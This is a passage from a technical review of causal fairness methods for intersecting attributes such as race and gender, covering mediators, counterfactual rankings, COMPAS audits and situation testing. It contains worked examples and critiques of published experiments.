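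Indirect effects are harder to estimate when one mediator affects another. Suppose race and gender affect schooling, schooling affects test scores, and both schooling and test scores affect wages. An analyst who leaves out schooling will attribute some of its effect to test scores, but adjusting for schooling in the usual way removes part of the disadvantage under study. The indirect effect through test scores alone also requires two values of schooling for the same person: the actual value for schooling's effect on wages, and a counterfactual value for its effect on test scores. These values are probably related, since a supportive family would raise both, but no dataset contains both for anyone.

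One response is to treat schooling as a mediator too. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) explains that this can identify effects for the two mediators in order, but does not generally recover the original effect through test scores alone. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) makes the related point that part of the effect passes through schooling and then test scores, so that part belongs to both mediators.

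Mortgage lending shows how artificial such a division can be. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analysed a 7.9-percentage-point racial gap in mortgage denials in New York State in 2022 and attributed 6.1 points to financial mediators, including 2.4 to the debt-to-income ratio and 1.4 to income. But income is part of that ratio, so a rise in income changes both. The study divided the total in proportion to products of regression coefficients, and another rule could have produced different shares.

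The order in which mediators are changed can affect how much of the effect is attributed to each, even when neither mediator affects the other. Suppose a job requires both a licence and a referral, and an applicant has neither. If she gets the licence first, it changes nothing, and the whole effect is attributed to the referral. If she gets the referral first, the whole effect is attributed to the licence. According to *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), the order doesn't matter when the model is linear and the mediators are independent after accounting for the sensitive attribute and confounders.

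### Ranges and uncertain graphs

Partial identification replaces a single estimate with the range of values consistent with the data and the remaining assumptions. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives such ranges for settings where treatment is randomized but unmeasured factors may influence both the mediator and the outcome. It also covers two mediators in sequence.

Even if sequential ignorability holds, some questions can only be answered with a range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* studies how many people a causal path harms. Suppose two scoring rules would each give jobs to half of all applicants. Switching from one rule to the other might harm nobody, or it might harm half the applicants and help the other half, and the averages would be the same in both cases.

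The range for an estimated effect can be too wide to be of much use. Rho and colleagues analysed COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. They estimated how much being male changes the chance of a high-risk score through criminal charges and prior record. The 95% interval ran from about -6 to +17 percentage points.

In the same study, the direct and indirect effects of race on the score were exactly zero because the causal graph had no path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues built that graph using a search algorithm and background assumptions. Their introductory diagram does include such a path, because a biased judge might treat the same conduct more strictly when the defendant is Black, which would give Black defendants longer records.

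In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resampled COMPAS data, searched each sample for causal graphs that fit it, and repeated the fairness audit with every graph. Their search allowed race to affect criminal history. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race, then computed what each would predict if white defendants had been Black. On average, 27% to 42% of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend changed, depending on the classifier. The results are not directly comparable with those of Rho and colleagues, who audited the COMPAS score itself, but their estimate of zero for race depends on leaving out the effect of race on criminal history.

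Researchers who consider many graphs must still make judgments about causes. In a simulation, Valério and colleagues first required only that the sensitive attribute come before the other variables. Changing the attribute then reversed 58% of one classifier's negative predictions, with an interval from 50 to 67%. When they instead forbade one arrow from the attribute, the figure fell to 0.4%, with an interval from 0 to 7%. A narrow interval therefore means that the permitted graphs give similar results, which can all be wrong. The method also assumes no hidden variables, an assumption that unmeasured motivation would violate in a study like the one in Odisha.

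*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) requires less causal knowledge because it works with clusters of variables, so an analyst can group linked mediators without specifying how they affect one another. In a test on census data, it compared predictions under joint interventions on gender and race and found only small differences between each of three combined groups and a fourth. The test measures total effects, which are the same in Models A, B and C, so it can detect Black women's 6-point disadvantage but cannot determine which remedy would remove it.

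## Setting different constraints for different attributes

Several attributes can lower the same mediator, and people may accept one attribute's effect on it as a basis for decisions while rejecting another's. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their method so that an analyst chooses, separately for each sensitive attribute, whether a decision may rely on that attribute's effect on a given mediator.

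### The moving company

The main example is a moving company that ranks job applicants by a qualification score Y, which depends partly on a weight-lifting score X. In the causal graph, gender and race each have one arrow to X and another to Y, and X has an arrow to Y. The arrows from gender and race to Y represent direct discrimination, such as a recruiter who gives women lower scores regardless of how much they can lift. The paths through X represent indirect discrimination, for which the company may have a defence in American law if it can show that the work requires lifting.

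Two equations produce the data:

X = f_X(G, R) + e

Y = f_Y(X, G, R) + u,

where e and u are errors particular to each applicant. Yang and colleagues' equation (1) gives the general form of such functions. It adds together a constant, a term for each non-sensitive cause, a term for each sensitive attribute, and a term for each product of two sensitive attributes. Their equation (2) applies this form to the qualification score. With the letters changed, it is

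f_Y(X, G, R) = c0 + c × X + c1 × G + c2 × R + h × G × R.

The function for lifting has the same form without X:

f_X(G, R) = a0 + a1 × G + a2 × R + k × G × R.

The method therefore contains its own interaction terms, h and k. When Yang and colleagues distinguish their approach from "inclusion of interaction terms", they can only mean that such terms are not enough. The coefficients measure how strongly gender and race affect lifting and qualification, but they don't determine whether the company may rely on those effects.

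The form has no product of X with an attribute, so it cannot represent Model B from the previous section, in which an employer gives Black women less credit for each point on a test. It also has no product of three attributes, so it cannot fully capture a penalty that falls only on disabled Black women. Yang and colleagues chose the form to keep their examples simple, and they note that rich enough data would support more flexible functions.

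### Counterfactual scores and fair rankings

The company ranks applicants by a counterfactual score, which is the score each applicant would have received as a member of one baseline group. Let g and r be an applicant's actual gender and race, x the actual lifting score, and g0 and r0 the gender and race of the baseline group. The formula for the counterfactual score depends on the status of the lifting score.

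| Status of X | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|
| Non-resolving | f_Y(f_X(g0, r0) + e, g0, r0) + u |
| Resolving for both attributes | f_Y(x, g0, r0) + u |
| Resolving for gender only | f_Y(f_X(g, r0) + e, g0, r0) + u |
| Resolving for race only | f_Y(f_X(g0, r) + e, g0, r0) + u |

If X is non-resolving, the company replaces gender and race everywhere. A woman then gets credit for the weight she would have lifted as a man, which Yang and colleagues compare to affirmative action. If X is resolving, the company keeps the actual lifting score and removes only direct discrimination. The last two formulas apply to a semi-resolving mediator. If X is resolving for gender only, the company calculates what a woman would have lifted as a woman of the baseline race. The errors e and u stay the same throughout, so an applicant who lifts more than others of the same race and gender keeps that advantage.

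The formula for semi-resolving mediators was added after the 2020 preprint. The preprint already allowed a mediator to be resolving for one attribute and not for another, but it gave formulas only for the non-resolving and fully resolving cases. Kilbertus and colleagues, who introduced resolving variables, defined them relative to a single protected attribute, so they did not have to consider mediators that are resolving for only some attributes.

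Yang and colleagues call a ranking counterfactually fair if changing an applicant's gender and race would not change the probability of his or her getting any particular rank. In symbols,

P(rank of Y(a) = k | x, a) = P(rank of Y(b) = k | x, a)

for every rank k, every x, and every pair of different attribute combinations a and b. Here a is the applicant's actual combination, Y(b) is the score with combination b, and chance breaks any ties. The definition adapts Kusner and colleagues' criterion by putting a rank in place of a decision. Yang and colleagues mention weaker versions, such as requiring only the same expected rank.

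Ranking by counterfactual scores satisfies the definition if the causal model is correct and the data are sufficient to estimate it. For example, if X is non-resolving, a Black woman's score depends on the baseline values and her own e and u, which would all be the same if she were a white man. If X is resolving, her score also depends on x, which the definition holds fixed.

The published proof covers the semi-resolving case in one sentence, which describes it as similar. When X is resolving for gender only, this is true only if a woman's gender is changed to man in the equation for Y and kept the same in the equation for X. If the change also raised her lifting score, her rank could change and the ranking would fail the definition.

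### One applicant, four scores

A small example shows how much depends on the status of the mediator. Let the equations be

X = 10 - 4G - 2R

Y = X - G - R,

with no errors and with white men as the baseline. A Black woman lifts 10 - 4 - 2 = 4, and her actual score is 4 - 1 - 1 = 2.

If X is non-resolving, her lifting score and her counterfactual score both become 10. If X is resolving for both attributes, her lifting score stays at 4 and the company removes only the two direct penalties, so her counterfactual score is 4. If X is resolving for gender only, the company adds back the 2 lifting points she lost because of race but not the 4 she lost because of gender, which gives 6. If X is resolving for race only, the company adds back the 4 points but not the 2, which gives 8.

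| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| X non-resolving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X resolving for both | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| X resolving for gender only | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| X resolving for race only | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The error terms restore individual differences. A Black woman who lifts 7 instead of the predicted 4 has e = 3. If X is resolving for gender only and u is zero, she scores 6 + 3 = 9, which is higher than the average woman of either race and one point lower than the average man.

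All four counterfactual scores come from the same data and the same coefficients. The actual scores have a joint contrast of 2 - 10 = -8 and an interaction contrast of 2 - 5 - 7 + 10 = 0. A comparison of merged groups would show the 8-point gap and a test for interaction would show no interaction, but neither result would help the company choose between 4, 6, 8 and 10. That choice depends on whether it is fair to rely on women's lower lifting scores, and whether it is fair to rely on Black applicants' lower lifting scores.

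Nothing in this example is intersectional, because race has the same effect on women as on men in these equations. The company could therefore also arrive at 6 by correcting for race and gender one at a time. Removing the whole effect of race adds 3 points, 2 through lifting and 1 directly, and removing the direct effect of gender adds 1, so the Black woman's score rises from 2 to 6. The example shows only that the analyst has to keep the two attributes apart. Once race and gender interact in producing the lifting score, the right correction for race depends on the applicant's gender, so the analyst can no longer make the two corrections independently.

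In their own data for the moving company, Yang and colleagues set the effect of race on lifting to zero. With no such effect to remove, accepting gender's effect alone gives exactly the same scores as accepting both, so these data do not test the semi-resolving formula either.

### What merging loses

If a single product category replaces gender and race, it has one arrow to X and one to Y. The company can then either accept the category's effect on lifting, which gives the Black woman a score of 4, or reject it, which gives her a 10, so she cannot score 6 or 8.

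Merging attributes removes options for setting constraints, and the number removed grows quickly as attributes and mediators are added. When attributes are kept separate, an analyst makes one yes-or-no judgement about each mediator for each attribute. Two attributes and three mediators therefore require six judgements, which allow 64 different sets of constraints. Merging the two attributes leaves three judgements, which allow only eight sets.

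A defender of merging could reply that the company can compute the Black woman's lifting score as if she were a white woman, and everything else as if she were a white man, which gives the required 10 - 4 = 6. This step is legitimate. It is an edge intervention, which *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) describes as one that sets a variable's value separately for each arrow leaving it. Here the merged variable takes the value "white woman" on the arrow to X and "white man" on the arrow to Y.

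The reply works for the Black woman, but the company has to rank everyone. If it puts "white woman" on the arrow to X for all applicants, white men also get a lifting score of 6, and everybody ties. To leave men at 10, the value has to depend on the applicant's own category, with "white woman" for Black and white women and "white man" for Black and white men. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, mention that an intervention can assign a function of other variables instead of a constant, though they don't develop the idea. The function needed here is "change the race and keep the gender". Writing it down requires knowing which categories share a gender, which means treating race and gender as separate attributes again.

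When gender and race are separate variables, the company needs only constants to constrain them differently. It sets race to white on both arrows from race, sets gender to male on the arrow from gender to Y, and leaves the arrow from gender to X unchanged.

Merging gender and race into four categories loses no data, because anyone can recover both attributes from the category, but it leaves no way to state a constraint on one attribute and not the other. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) describes edge interventions as a natural tool when a treatment has several components that act in different ways and could in principle be set separately. A race-and-gender category fits this description if its components are separable, which some critics of the causal approach deny.

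Some studies do use single arrows. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) look for discrimination by comparing decisions about people similar to a complainant with decisions about people similar to the complainant's counterfactual self. To test for intersectional discrimination in a simulated law school admissions rule based on grades and test scores, they merge race and gender into one node, with the value 1 for non-white women and 0 for everyone else. Merging the attributes detected many more cases than requiring proof of race discrimination and sex discrimination separately.

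But their merged variable has only two values, and 0 could mean a white man, a white woman or a non-white man. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that the counterfactual covers all three at once. If the moving company merged the attributes this way and the four groups were equal in size, a Black woman's non-resolving score would be about 7.3, the average of 10, 5 and 7. No group has that score, so it is hard to say what treating her fairly would have meant.

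Alvarez and Ruggieri leave the choice of acceptable causal routes to a later stage, when the decision-maker may justify using grades and test scores as a business requirement. That justification might cover gender but not race, and the merged graph has no separate arrow for gender to which it could apply.

### When the choice of baseline matters

Yang and colleagues call the choice of baseline group "essentially arbitrary". They use the disadvantaged intersectional group in their implementation, but add that the most advantaged group or an average over all groups would also satisfy their definition. They leave the consequences of the choice to future work. The derivation below, which is not theirs, shows that for a ranking the choice is harmless in most cases covered by their linear model, with one exception.

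Suppose Black women lose one more point of lifting for a reason that affects only them, such as local gyms that turn them away:

X = 10 - 4G - 2R - GR.

A Black woman now lifts 3, and her actual score is 1. Suppose also that X is resolving for gender only. With white men as the baseline, the company calculates what each applicant would have lifted if white. A man would have lifted 10 and a woman 6, a gender gap of 4. With Black men as the baseline, a man would have lifted 8 and a woman 3 if Black. Subtracting the direct penalty for race leaves 7 and 2, a gap of 5.

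Without errors, men rank above women with either baseline, but errors can change the order. For example, a woman might lift 4.5 points more than the average for her group, while a man lifts the average for his. She gets the job with the white baseline, where she scores 10.5 and he scores 10, but he gets it with the Black baseline, where she scores 6.5 and he scores 7.

To see when this can happen, write B for the part of the score that comes directly from the baseline attributes:

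B = c0 + c1 × g0 + c2 × r0 + h × g0 × r0.

B is the same for every applicant. Substituting the linear equations into the four formulas gives these counterfactual scores:

non-resolving: B + c × f_X(g0, r0) + [c × e + u]

resolving for both: B + [c × x + u]

resolving for gender only: B + c × (a0 + a2 × r0) + [c × (a1 + k × r0) × g + c × e + u]

resolving for race only: B + c × (a0 + a1 × g0) + [c × (a2 + k × g0) × r + c × e + u]

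Only the terms in square brackets differ between applicants, so only they can affect the order. In the first two lines, the brackets contain no baseline value, so the ranking is the same for every baseline. The brackets contain r0 in the third line and g0 in the fourth, but only multiplied by c × k, so these baseline values disappear if k is zero.

The baseline can therefore change the ranking in this model only if the mediator is semi-resolving, the two attributes interact in producing it, and it affects Y (otherwise c is zero). An interaction in the equation for Y makes no difference, because h appears only in B. Even when all three conditions hold, two applicants of the same gender never swap places if X is resolving for gender only. A man and a woman swap only if their scores are close enough for the change in the gender gap, here one point, to reverse their order.

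Because race must make no difference, all women must be the same distance behind men, but that distance can be 4 or 5 points, depending on the baseline. Using the white baseline means treating the extra point that only Black women lose as an effect of race and removing it, which leaves a gap of 4. If we use the Black baseline instead, we treat that point as an effect of gender, so the gap is 5 for all women, including white women, who did not originally lose the extra point.

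This ranks a white woman who lifts 10.5 below a white man who lifts 10, which is odd in a ranking meant to be free of direct discrimination. The white baseline puts a Black woman who lifts 7.5 above a Black man who lifts 8, but this can be defended because she would have lifted 8.5 if the gyms had not turned her away. The white baseline is therefore the better choice, and not an arbitrary one, for a loss caused by racism towards Black women. If the company instead left the extra point with Black women alone, they would score 5 and white women 6, so race would still affect the ranking.

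The layoff at General Motors has the same structure, because the company hired white women, but not Black women, for the cushion room. Suppose a court accepted the effect of gender on hiring dates but rejected the effect of race. With a white baseline, the court would give Emma DeGraffenreid the hiring date of a white woman who applied in 1965, and she would keep her job. With a Black baseline, it would leave her with a date after 1970 and give the white women of the cushion room dates after 1970 as well, so all of them would lose their jobs.

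Averaging over baselines still requires the judgement. If the moving company gives the four groups equal weight, the gender gap is 4.5 and the woman and man in the example tie. If it weights the groups by their share of applicants, the gap is 4 + p, where p is the share of applicants who are Black. A woman's chance of beating a particular man would then depend on the race of the other applicants.

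Mediation analysis has a similar problem with reference points. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the four-way decomposition as relying on an "arbitrarily chosen fixed reference level" of the mediator.

The proof covers only rankings, where adding the same number to every score does not change the order. If the company hired everyone above a fixed score, the baseline would matter even without an interaction. In the original example with X non-resolving, everyone scores 10 with a white male baseline and 2 with a Black female one, so with a pass mark of 5 the company would hire everyone under the first baseline and nobody under the second.

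The proof also depends on the model having no term that multiplies X by the attributes. Suppose X is fully resolving, and an employer counts each point of lifting as one point for white men but only two thirds of a point for Black women. One applicant has x = 9 and u = 0, and another has x = 6 and u = 2.5. The first wins by 9 to 8.5 with white men as the baseline, but the second wins by 6.5 to 6 with Black women as the baseline, because the baseline determines how much lifting counts relative to everything else.

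Numeric attributes make the choice even harder. Yang and colleagues suggest that one could treat every applicant as a 45-year-old Black woman. If the gender gap in lifting varies with age, and lifting is resolving for gender only, the company would apply the gap found among 45-year-olds to applicants aged 25 and 60.

### Attributes at more than one level

In the moving-company graph, neither gender nor race causes the other. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, consider pairs of sensitive attributes where one does. Their main example pairs an individual attribute, perceived racial discrimination, with the socioeconomic status of the person's neighbourhood, which can affect how much discrimination the person experiences. They criticize research on intersectional fairness, including Yang and colleagues' preprint, for treating attributes as independent. They call a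 decision fair if it would have been the same had the person received advantaged treatment at both the individual and neighbourhood levels. When only some causal routes are unfair, they apply this test to those routes alone.

A variation on the earlier arithmetic shows where the link between attributes matters. Let N = 1 for someone in a poor neighbourhood and D = 1 for someone who experiences discrimination, and let a health measure be

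I = 10 - 2N - 3D.

A person with both disadvantages has I = 5. Correcting for discrimination alone raises this to 8. Correcting for the neighbourhood alone raises it to 7 if she would have faced discrimination in a richer area too, and to 10 if she would not. Correcting for both gives 10 in either case. Correcting for neighbourhoods alone therefore requires knowing how they affect discrimination, but correcting for both does not.

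Mhasawade and Chunara's own formula has this property. In their main example, the unfair routes to the outcome Y are those that pass through an individual characteristic I, and they treat discrimination's direct effect on Y as fair. The total unfair effect is

(effect of I on Y) × (effect of D on I + effect of N on I),

with no term for the effect of N on D. They subtract this amount, or a chosen fraction of it, from the prediction. As printed, the formula subtracts the same amount from everyone, which would leave any ranking exactly as it was. To change a ranking, the correction has to depend on each person's own attributes, as Yang and colleagues' scores do.

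Yang and colleagues take the disadvantaged group as the baseline, while Mhasawade and Chunara take the advantaged groups. Their model is linear, with no product of the two attributes, so it cannot represent a loss that falls only on people with both disadvantages. It also means that the gap does not vary with the baseline. But their examples predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person smokes, where the choice of baseline can matter as it does for a pass mark.

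They require that no unmeasured factor influence both attributes, and that no individual characteristic cause the neighbourhood one. The second requirement leads them to exclude averages such as mean neighbourhood income, to which each resident's income contributes. This creates a problem for their main example, neighbourhood socioeconomic status, which researchers usually measure by combining residents' incomes, schooling and jobs.

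Their second example, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, does set different constraints for different attributes. For nationality, which they treat as the higher-level attribute, they count the routes that begin with education or marital status as unfair. For sex, they count the direct route and the routes that begin with marital status as unfair. When they correct for sex, they remove from education only the part of its effect that came through marital status, so any effect of sex on education by another route stays in the prediction.

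A label such as "resolving for gender" cannot express this constraint because it covers all of gender's effects on a mediator, while Mhasawade and Chunara accept or reject gender's influence on education depending on the path it takes. Kilbertus and colleagues had already noted that a more comprehensive treatment would judge every path that ends in the decision, which they called "tedious in practice". Semi-resolving mediators are a compromise between judging whole variables and judging every path. They require one judgement for each pair of attribute and mediator, which is enough as long as an attribute's effects on a mediator are all acceptable or all unacceptable.

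## What tests of causal methods have shown

Semi-resolving mediators are the clearest difference between Yang and colleagues' method and merging attributes, but none of their experiments uses one. They tried the method on simulated job applicants, on criminal risk scores and, in the 2020 preprint, on medical records. Wherever the data had a mediator, they treated it as acceptable for all the attributes or for none. (They also re-ranked 51 American computer science departments, with size and region in place of gender and race, which brought more small departments into the top 20.)

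### The moving company

The main simulation has 2,000 applicants, of whom 37% are women and 37% are Black, with race and gender independent. On average, women score 1 point lower than men on lifting, and race has no effect on it. Each point of lifting adds 0.8 to the qualification score, and direct discrimination subtracts 0.12 for women and 0.08 for Black applicants. Yang and colleagues list no interaction between race and gender, although they argue that a model of intersectional effects needs one.

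They ran the simulation 100 times and looked at who got the first 50, 100 and 200 places.

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 40% | 23% | 23% | 14% |
| Share of top places, original ranking | 62–64% | 27–28% | 6% | 3–9% |

The 9% must be a mistake, because the other three groups already take at least 95% of the places.

A group's selection rate is its share of the places divided by its share of the applicants, so a rate of 1 means proportional selection. In the original ranking, the rate is about 1.6 for white men and 1.2 for Black men. Yang and colleagues then treated lifting as resolving and removed the two direct penalties. The remaining score is 0.8 times lifting plus an error term, and neither part depends on race, so Black men and white men should have the same selection rate. But they report 1.5 for Black men and just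 over 1 for white men. The preprint has the same figures, and neither version explains them.

The correction seems to overshoot. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, the selection rates imply that Black men's average score was about 0.15 standard deviations below white men's before the correction and about 0.2 above it afterwards. That is roughly what would happen if the company removed the penalty twice. Another result in the preprint fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues measured how far the groups' shares depart from proportional representation throughout the ranking. If lifting is non-resolving, the corrected scores should have the same distribution in every group, which should make this ranking the most proportional, but it was less proportional than the resolving one. Such an error would not affect the definition of fairness, but it would make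 the selection rates poor evidence of how the method works.

Yang and colleagues compare their causal ranking with a quota for race, which sorts Black and white applicants separately and fills the places in proportion. With the stated weights, the two methods should pick almost the same people, because they differ only in that the quota leaves the direct penalty of 0.12 for women in place. These data therefore cannot show much advantage for the causal method, even if its correction works as intended.

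The loss to the employer was small. Yang and colleagues compared the total original score of the people selected with that of the original top group. The loss was at most 1% in the published version and 3 to 4% in the preprint. Because the original scores include the direct penalties, some of the measured loss comes from removing discrimination.

The preprint has two other versions of the company. In one, Black men make up half of the applicants, and the correction changed the selection rates less. In the other, which would have been a good test of a semi-resolving mediator, Black applicants lift 0.1 points more than white applicants, perhaps because of experience in similar jobs, but still face the direct penalty of 0.08. The extra lifting is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which cancels the penalty. An audit of group rates would find no racial gap among men or among women, although the company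 marks down every Black applicant.

If lifting is resolving for both attributes, removing the penalty puts Black applicants 0.08 ahead. If it is resolving for gender only, the company also removes their advantage in lifting, and the racial gap stays at zero. The two judgements give different rankings here, but Yang and colleagues report results only for the resolving and non-resolving cases.

### Age as a third attribute

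The published version adds a simulation with 10,000 applicants and a numeric attribute, age. Lifting hardly changes with age before 45, declines slightly between 45 and 55, and declines faster after 55. The weights are 0.05 for age's effect on lifting, 0.7 for lifting's effect on the qualification score, and 0.1 for each of the direct effects of gender, race and age. Race again has no effect on lifting, but Black applicants average 45 years old and white applicants 35.

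Yang and colleagues wanted a ranking free of racial and age discrimination that still allowed for the gender difference in lifting. This requires treating lifting as a semi-resolving mediator, acceptable for gender but not for age. They treated it as fully resolving, which leaves age's effect through lifting in the ranking. Based on the weights, that effect is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, about a quarter of the total age effect of 0.135.

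The remainder was too small to matter much. In the corrected ranking, age made no material difference to selection, Black men did better than before, and utility fell by at most 1%. With a race quota, selection rates still fell for every group from about age 50. This is the paper's best result for the causal method, which handles a numeric attribute without sorting people into age bands. But a race quota is a weak comparison, because nobody would expect it to correct for age. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with a quota for merged groups or with any merged-group measure.

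### Moving whole groups up or down

With categorical attributes and linear equations, the method adds the same number to the score of everyone in an intersectional group, so it never changes the order of two people in the same group. In the earlier four-score example, it added 2, 4, 6 or 8 points to every Black woman's score, depending on the status of the mediator. The preprint also says that the order within a group stays the same, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for the moving company, where both versions report a limited amount of reordering within groups.

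If the mediator is non-resolving, the number to add doesn't even require a causal model. Suppose the company estimates both equations by least squares, with interaction terms. Then

counterfactual score = own score - average of own group + average of baseline group.

Anyone with the four group averages can compute this, and a quota for each of the four merged groups would pick nearly the same people. The causal equations matter only if the mediator is resolving for at least one attribute, because the company then has to separate how much of each group's disadvantage it may keep from how much it must remove.

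In an experiment on COMPAS scores, Yang and colleagues used data on 4,162 defendants with at least one prior arrest, of whom 59% were Black men, 25% white men, 10% Black women and 6% white women. The mediator was the number of prior arrests, and the outcome was the COMPAS score, ranked from lowest to highest risk. In their hypothetical use of the ranking, people at the top would get priority for release or support. White men made up 33 to 38% of the top 500, 1,000 and 1,500 in the original ranking, and Black men made up 46 to 49%.

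Treating prior arrests as resolving increased the selection rates of Black men and Black women and greatly reduced that of white men. When Yang and colleagues treated prior arrests as non-resolving, all of the first 500 places went to Black defendants, although the first 1,000 and 1,500 were close to proportional. This is likely because many people share the lowest possible score. Suppose the lowest score is 1, Black men average 6 and white men average 4. A Black man who scores 1 is 5 points below his group's average, while no white man can be more than 3 points below his. Subtracting group averages therefore puts every Black man who scores 1 ahead of every white man. An additive error makes little sense for a score of this kind.

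On COMPAS, both corrected rankings were also less proportional than the original by the preprint's measure of representation, because they put so many Black men near the top. The utility loss was 3 to 8% when prior arrests were treated as resolving and 3 to 10% when they were treated as non-resolving. The loss formula assumes that high scores are better, but this ranking puts low scores first, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the formula.

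The sample also leaves out anyone without a prior arrest, although prior arrests are the mediator. If race affects whether a person has any prior arrests, the estimate omits that part of the effect. The outcome is the COMPAS score, not whether the person reoffended, so the experiment cannot show whether the corrected rankings predict reoffending better or worse.

Yang and colleagues treat prior arrests as non-resolving because racial discrimination may affect them. That reason supports removing only the effect of race, but their ranking also removes the effect of gender. A semi-resolving formula would have matched their argument.

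The preprint's medical data, which cover 15,675 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, have no mediator. Yang and colleagues ranked these people by use of medical services to decide who should get extra help. White women had the highest selection rates and Black women the lowest, and the correction made the rates more equal. The utility loss was much higher than before, at 13.6 to 18.8%, because a few people use far more care than everyone else. Here the analysis merges the attributes, since it fits a separate curve for the effect of age in each of the four groups.

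### Ranking new applicants

An employer may also want to rank applicants whose qualification scores it does not yet have. Yang and colleagues trained ListNet, a program that learns from ranked lists, on data they had corrected. They then ranked new people with it, using the new people's data either as recorded or after correction. Average precision measures how well the top of a predicted ranking agrees with a reference ranking.

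| Training data | New data | Moving company | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | 77% | 63% |
| Corrected, mediator non-resolving | Uncorrected | 27% | 50% |
| Corrected, mediator non-resolving | Corrected | 91% | 74% |
| Corrected, mediator resolving | Uncorrected | 68% | 58% |
| Corrected, mediator resolving | Corrected | 83% | 79% |

The moving-company figures come from 50 pairs of training and test data. The preprint has the same five figures from only 10 pairs. The COMPAS results also come from the preprint.

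Correcting only the training data works poorly in the non-resolving case. The model learns from lifting scores adjusted to resemble the baseline group's, but then ranks women and men by their actual scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that this approach "works reasonably well", which may be true of the 68% but not of the 27%. To get the better results, the employer must know each new applicant's race and gender and run the causal model on them before ranking, which many employers could not or would not do.

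The 77% and 91% figures probably measure agreement with different rankings, so the rise should not be read as a gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues define the reference as the ranking by observed (uncorrected) scores. If they used that reference for both figures, a model trained on corrected scores reproduced the uncorrected ranking better than a model trained on the uncorrected scores themselves, which is hard to believe. The reference for the 91% is more likely the corrected ranking, in which case the figure shows only that ListNet can learn the corrected order.

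The preprint and the published version also differ on which group is harmed when the new data stay uncorrected. Both measure what share of the people who belong in the top 200 the model places there. In the non-resolving case, this share falls for men in the preprint but for women in the published version. The published result is the expected one, since women's recorded lifting scores are lower.

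### Counterfactual situation testing

The later experiments described below do not fill the gap left by these, because none both keeps race and gender separate and lets the analyst accept a mediator for one but not the other. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) keeps protected attributes as separate nodes in a causal graph, but it presents a logical calculus for checking fairness and reports no experiments.

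Alvarez and Ruggieri start from situation testing, an established way to look for discrimination against an individual. To test a woman's complaint against a bank, an analyst finds equal numbers of women and men with finances like hers, then compares the two groups' rejection rates. Their version instead uses men who resemble her male counterfactual. In their example, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, and her male counterfactual has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852.

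They tested this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Being a woman lowers both salary and balance, and the bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. Under that rule, the bank would reject both the woman in the example and her male counterpart. They give acceptance probabilities of 13.5% for women and 40% for men. These add up to the overall rate of 53.5%, so they must be shares of all applicants. The acceptance rates within each group are about 39% for women and 61% for men.

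With 15 people in each comparison group, ordinary situation testing found possible discrimination against 55 women, and the counterfactual version found it against 288. With 250 people in each group, the numbers were 204 and 534. The difference comes from how the tests treat salary and balance, not from the counterfactual version being more sensitive. Ordinary situation testing compares people with the same salary and balance, which treats both as resolving for gender. The counterfactual version lets both change with gender, which treats them as non-resolving. Which count is appropriate depends on whether the bank may rely on salaries that reflect past discrimination.

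The method usefully extends counterfactual fairness, which checks only whether one person's decision would change. On that test, the bank's decision would change from rejection to approval for 376 of the women. Comparing groups of similar people gives each case a confidence interval, and with groups of 15 the difference was statistically significant for 241 of the 376. Including the decisions made about similar people also raised the number of possible cases from 376 to 420.

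For two attributes, Alvarez and Ruggieri call discrimination multiple if the test finds it for gender and again for race, and intersectional if the test finds it for the merged attribute. These definitions make the merged test likely to detect more cases, as it did in their law school simulation, because a claim of multiple discrimination needs two significant results, each at the stricter level of 0.025, while an intersectional claim needs one at 0.05. The merged test can also find discrimination when two separate penalties add up, so it resembles a test of the joint contrast more than a test of the interaction contrast.

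The multiple version keeps race and gender separate, but each run changes every variable that the attribute affects. An analyst therefore cannot accept salary as a basis for decisions with respect to gender and reject it with respect to race.

### Isolating the interaction

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, define intersectional discrimination more narrowly: the interaction contrast differs from zero, and neither gender nor race has an effect of its own. They call discrimination multiple if gender and race each affect the outcome and the interaction contrast is zero, and compounded if gender, race and their interaction all have effects.

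They cite Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, in which age and sexual orientation together caused a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone. Their other example, a field experiment by Doris Weichselbaumer, fits less well. Employers invited women with Turkish names to interviews less often than women with German-sounding names, and even less often if the Turkish applicants wore headscarves. A Turkish name alone was therefore a disadvantage, so this would be compounded discrimination at most.

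The formal definition has a more serious problem. Kanubala and Valera measure the effect of gender as the difference in approval rates between all women and all men, and the effect of race in the same way. When the four groups are the same size, as in their simulations, both differences can be zero only if Black women and white men are approved at the same rate. Discrimination that leaves Black women worse off than white men could then never count as intersectional.

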